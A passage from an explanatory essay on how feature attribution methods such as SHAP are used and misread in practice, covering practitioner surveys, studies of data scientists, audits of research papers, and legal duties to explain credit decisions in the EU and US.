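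But those explanations and links offered evidence about the answer, while a feature attribution describes the model. The participants who saw that marital status had raised a prediction of high income could not tell from this what the person earned. An attribution gives people something to check mainly when an input is false, out of date or irrelevant.

A bank could use the confidence score to pick out applications that need a closer look and the attribution to suggest which entries to verify. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues come closest to testing this combination. They found no significant benefit from adding explanations to displayed confidence, but their tasks contained no false records for participants to discover.

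## How attributions are read and used in practice

People who use feature attribution at work choose the method, judge whether its output is right, and draw conclusions from it themselves, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the explanation and the task. Surveys, observation and audits of published papers describe how people use attributions at work, but they rarely show what would have happened without the explanations.

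### What practitioners report

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model. Nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. Of these, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. Respondents could give more than one answer to each question.

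| Question | Answers (number of people out of 34) |
|---|---|
| What was the explanation for? | Understanding patterns in data (20), increasing trust (20), debugging (18), complying with regulations (3) |
| Why this method? | Easy to use or well documented (18), popular (16), backed by rigorous research (10) |
| How did you check it? | Against expert knowledge (15), sanity checks (13), a quantitative measure (12), a user study (4) |
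| Did it help? | Significantly (15), moderately (11), slightly (5), not at all (1), not applicable (2) |

Fifteen of the 34 people (44.1%) also reported that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same number reported that explanations had helped significantly, though these were not necessarily the same people. Twenty-six found explanations at least moderately helpful. Since 26 and 15 add up to seven more than 34, at least seven people found explanations helpful without knowing how to check their quality.

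Attributions can help with debugging even without such a check. A developer who follows an attribution to a stray word in the training data has found a real fault, whether or not the other scores were right. But the 20 people who wanted to understand patterns in their data would still need the check, because a false pattern can look as convincing as a true one.

The sample of 34 practitioners is small. Even if it were random, the true share who don't know how to check quality could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. It was not random, since 24 worked in universities and only six in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, which would make the satisfaction figures too high. The nine people who used only interpretable models were even more satisfied, and seven of them reported significant help. That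 result fits the views of Rudin, who co-wrote the paper, but with only nine people the difference could easily be due to chance.

Researchers seldom test explanations on people either. For the same paper, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023–2024. It classified 77% of the papers as mainly proposing a new method, 56% as testing faithfulness, and 11% as including a user study. Only 18% were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps, so these figures describe explainability research more broadly.

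Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, an error rate of 12%. This matters for a share as small as 11%, because if the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a user study, the measured share would be about 12% even if no paper had one. Errors are probably rarer on such a simple question, and the share was similar at every conference, between 9% and 11%, but the hand check is too small to confirm that errors are rarer. In a further check on two 2025 conferences, for computer vision and language processing, the share was about 19%.

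*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a much lower figure. Of the 18,254 papers it searched, 253 mentioned terms such as "user experiments" and 128 (0.7%) had evaluated explanations with people. A keyword search misses studies that describe their participants in other words, so 0.7% is best read as a minimum. The two figures also cover different sets of papers, but both suggest that most new methods reach users without a test of whether they help.

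### Data scientists with a faulty dataset

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they used interpretability tools to examine a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had altered the data to imitate problems that other data scientists had described in interviews. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. All participants received a tutorial and then answered questions that should have led them to the problems.

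| Problem | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| 10% of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two columns recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data might not work today | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve a model | 8 |

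The scoring was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. The two problems that most participants noticed were the ones they could work out without studying a chart closely. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The charts showed the false ages as a spike in predicted income at 38. Some participants saw the spike and explained it away. One ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The agreement meant little, because the test and the model had both used the altered data. Several participants also trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Many people in the 2026 survey chose their methods for the same reasons.

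Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and tools. For each of the three kinds of chart, at most 6% could accurately describe what the score axis measured, and about half did not understand it at all. Many in that half thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels, a mistake that would lead them to misread even a faithful attribution.

For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so the chart's content affected their judgment. But they were not significantly less willing to deploy the model, and few people in any group wrote that something looked wrong. Overall, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for deployment.

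People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the task less demanding. This supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, at least for reading a chart correctly. More experienced participants were somewhat less confident in the explanations. The correlation was only −0.17, so experience accounts for about 3% of the variation, although Kaur and colleagues call the link strong.

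Data scientists missed most of the planted problems while looking at the charts, but neither study had a group that worked without the tools, so the results don't show whether the charts made them miss more. A person who works with a model for months may also learn to read its charts better than someone who sees them for an hour. The hardest finding to dismiss is the mismatch between how well people understood the charts and how well they thought they did.

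### Research papers that treat scores as findings

When researchers misread attributions, their errors can enter the published record. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, audited 181 business-research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, drawn from three lists of leading journals and two broader databases. Human coders and a language model classified each paper, and the team resolved the disagreements.

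The audit looked for papers that turned a claim about the model into a claim about the world. For example, a paper might go from "a larger discount lowers the model's predicted renewal rate" to "a larger discount lowers renewal", which is a claim about customers that SHAP doesn't establish, for the reasons given in the causal analysis of value functions. Wang and colleagues found this change in 42.5% of the papers. They cite papers that used SHAP to identify the smartphone features that customers prefer and the causes of hotel guests' satisfaction, and one that recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

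The error was less common in the leading journals, where nine of 56 papers (16.1%) contained it. The overall rate implies about 77 papers with the error, so it appeared in about 68 of the other 125 (54%). Stricter reviewing may explain the gap, as may differences in topic or in the authors' training.

These percentages depend on which claims count as doubtful. One of Wang and colleagues' examples says that positive SHAP values show a "facilitative effect" on the outcome, which is a claim about the world. Another refers to the importance of features "in predicting" the outcome, which a generous reader could take as a statement about the model. The audit classified wording and did not check whether each paper's conclusion was false, and a feature that the model uses may well affect the outcome too.

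To see how often such conclusions would be wrong, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows, with different numbers of features, correlations, curves and interactions. They trained a model on each dataset and made two comparisons:

- **Direction:** when one feature changes, does its SHAP value move the same way as the true outcome?
- **Strength:** does the ranking of features by average absolute SHAP value match the ranking that SHAP gives for the true equation?

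The second comparison is fairer than ranking features by their weights in the equation, as the Bank of England staff did, because it uses the same definition of importance for both the model and the equation. A mismatch then means that the model has learned something different from the equation.

The explanations were often right on average, but some were badly wrong, even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features caused most of the errors, while nonlinear effects and interactions mattered little. A researcher with real data can't tell whether an explanation is right, so Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and checking whether their attributions agree. In the simulations, explanations tended to be more accurate when the models agreed, especially in how they ranked features.

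This check can't detect a cause that is missing from the data. In the simulated subscription business, equally accurate models would all have led to the same wrong advice about discounts. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers use attributions to propose hypotheses, then test them by other methods. This allows exploration but rules out using the attribution itself as the evidence, as many of the papers they audited did.

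### Legal duties to explain

Only three of the 34 people in the 2026 survey used explanations to comply with regulations, but some organisations have a legal duty to explain their decisions. European and American law define this duty differently, and neither requires a feature attribution.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Its preamble mentions a right to an explanation but is not binding. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation and that the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide how far the GDPR's duties went.

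The Court did so in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she would not understand them. The Court suggested that the company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

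The Court suggested describing the effect of changing the customer's data. A SHAP chart doesn't directly provide this because, as Bilodeau's theorem shows, it can be a poor guide to that effect. The company could find the effect by running its model again with different entries.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the developer must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. The start dates for the high-risk requirements have moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

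Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An attribution could help explain the main elements by listing the inputs that counted most. It doesn't explain the system's role. In a loan decision, for example, it doesn't show whether a loan officer reviewed the case, what cut-off the bank used or how often officers overrule the model.

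American law requires something closer to what an attribution provides. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason. A lender could list the features with the largest unfavourable bars in a SHAP chart as its reasons.

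The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose how to select those reasons. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. An income above the first average but below the second could be a reason for refusal only under the second method. SHAP scores depend on the choice of baseline in the same way.

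### An explainer with an interest in the outcome

Having to choose between two legitimate methods does little harm when everyone wants the most useful answer. Bordt and colleagues distinguish such cooperative settings, as when developers debug their own model, from adversarial ones. The setting is adversarial when a bank explains a decision to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because she may use the explanation to challenge the decision and the bank would prefer one that gives her no grounds to do so.

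A bank can change the main reason it gives for an applicant's risk score, without lying, by choosing a different comparison group. Suppose its model adds 10 points of risk for anyone who lives in a certain district, and the applicant lives there. If the bank compares her with all applicants, 20% of whom live in the district, the district scores 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 points. If it compares her with applicants at her local branch, 90% of whom live there, the district scores 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 point. If her debts score 5 points in both cases, the district is the main reason in the first case and a minor one in the second. Both sets of scores are exact, and the bank can defend either group as a sensible comparison.

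Bordt and colleagues list the comparison group as one of four choices, along with the explanation method, its settings and the shape of the model. They illustrate the choice of method by applying four methods to a census income model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest score to the ninth.

These choices multiply, so a bank that considers three methods, four comparison groups and five settings has 60 charts to pick from. If each chart had only a 5% chance of leaving the district out of the main reasons, and the charts were independent, the bank would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. Real charts are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but the applicant sees only the chart the bank selects.

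Bordt and colleagues argue that people trust an expert's explanations partly because they deal with the expert repeatedly and can find out when one was wrong. This is their answer to the objection that human explanations are also selective but still useful. An applicant usually gets a single explanation from the bank and can't test it. The bank isn't hiding a true account, because a complicated model has no unique internal reason for its output. The applicant would need access to the model even to show that other charts were possible, and she still couldn't show that the bank's chart is false.

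A regulator could narrow the choice by fixing the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance. The district would then get the same score for everyone in the applicant's position, either 8 points or 1, and the bank could no longer choose the flattering figure. This would improve on Regulation B, which allows a choice of methods, but the bank would still control the model. It could pick whichever of several equally accurate models gave the most convenient charts, or build one that behaves differently on the artificial rows the method uses, as in the attack by Slack and colleagues.

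The argument is weaker where the two sides share a goal. Bordt and colleagues count debugging and scientific research as cooperative, and to some extent medical diagnosis, since a company that sells diagnostic software wants doctors to succeed with it. But the company also wants to sell its software, so a hospital deciding whether to buy it has reason to be as cautious about the company's choice of heat maps as a loan applicant would be about a lender's explanation.

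### Testing the model directly

Bordt and colleagues think checking explanations is a poor remedy. An examiner who sees only a decision and its explanation can check little more than whether the two are consistent. If examiners can run the model, they don't need the bank's explanation and do better to test the decisions themselves.

An outsider can check some explanations more fully than others. An examiner could test the statement "You would have received the loan with €10,000 more income" by running the model once with the higher income and seeing whether the decision changes. "District: +1 point" doesn't predict a decision that could be tested this way. An examiner could recalculate the figure, but that would only confirm that the bank had used the method and comparison group it claimed to use.

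An examiner with access to the model could take 10,000 past applications, change only the district in each, and count how many decisions change. If 600 refusals become approvals, the district determined the outcome in 6% of the cases. The bank's choice of explanation method can't affect that number. The examiner should also run the unaltered applications and compare the outputs with the decisions the bank recorded at the time, in case the bank has supplied a different model for the test.

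Like interventional attributions, such a test may create applicants unlike any real ones, and it misses proxies for the district. To find those proxies, the examiner has to compare approval rates across districts for people who later repaid at similar rates, but the bank has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

Attributions can still help an examiner decide what to test when a model has hundreds of inputs and varying each one would take too long. The examiner has no interest in hiding the district, can compute several kinds of attribution, and can test any surprising score directly. But this requires access to the model, which a chart sent to each applicant doesn't provide.

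If society does not want the bank to have any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see only one solution, which is to forbid the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model. Rudin reaches the same conclusion because of concerns about the accuracy of explanations, while Bordt and colleagues are also concerned about the explainer's incentives. An interpretable model would give the bank less room to choose its reasons, although the bank could still choose among equally accurate interpretable models.
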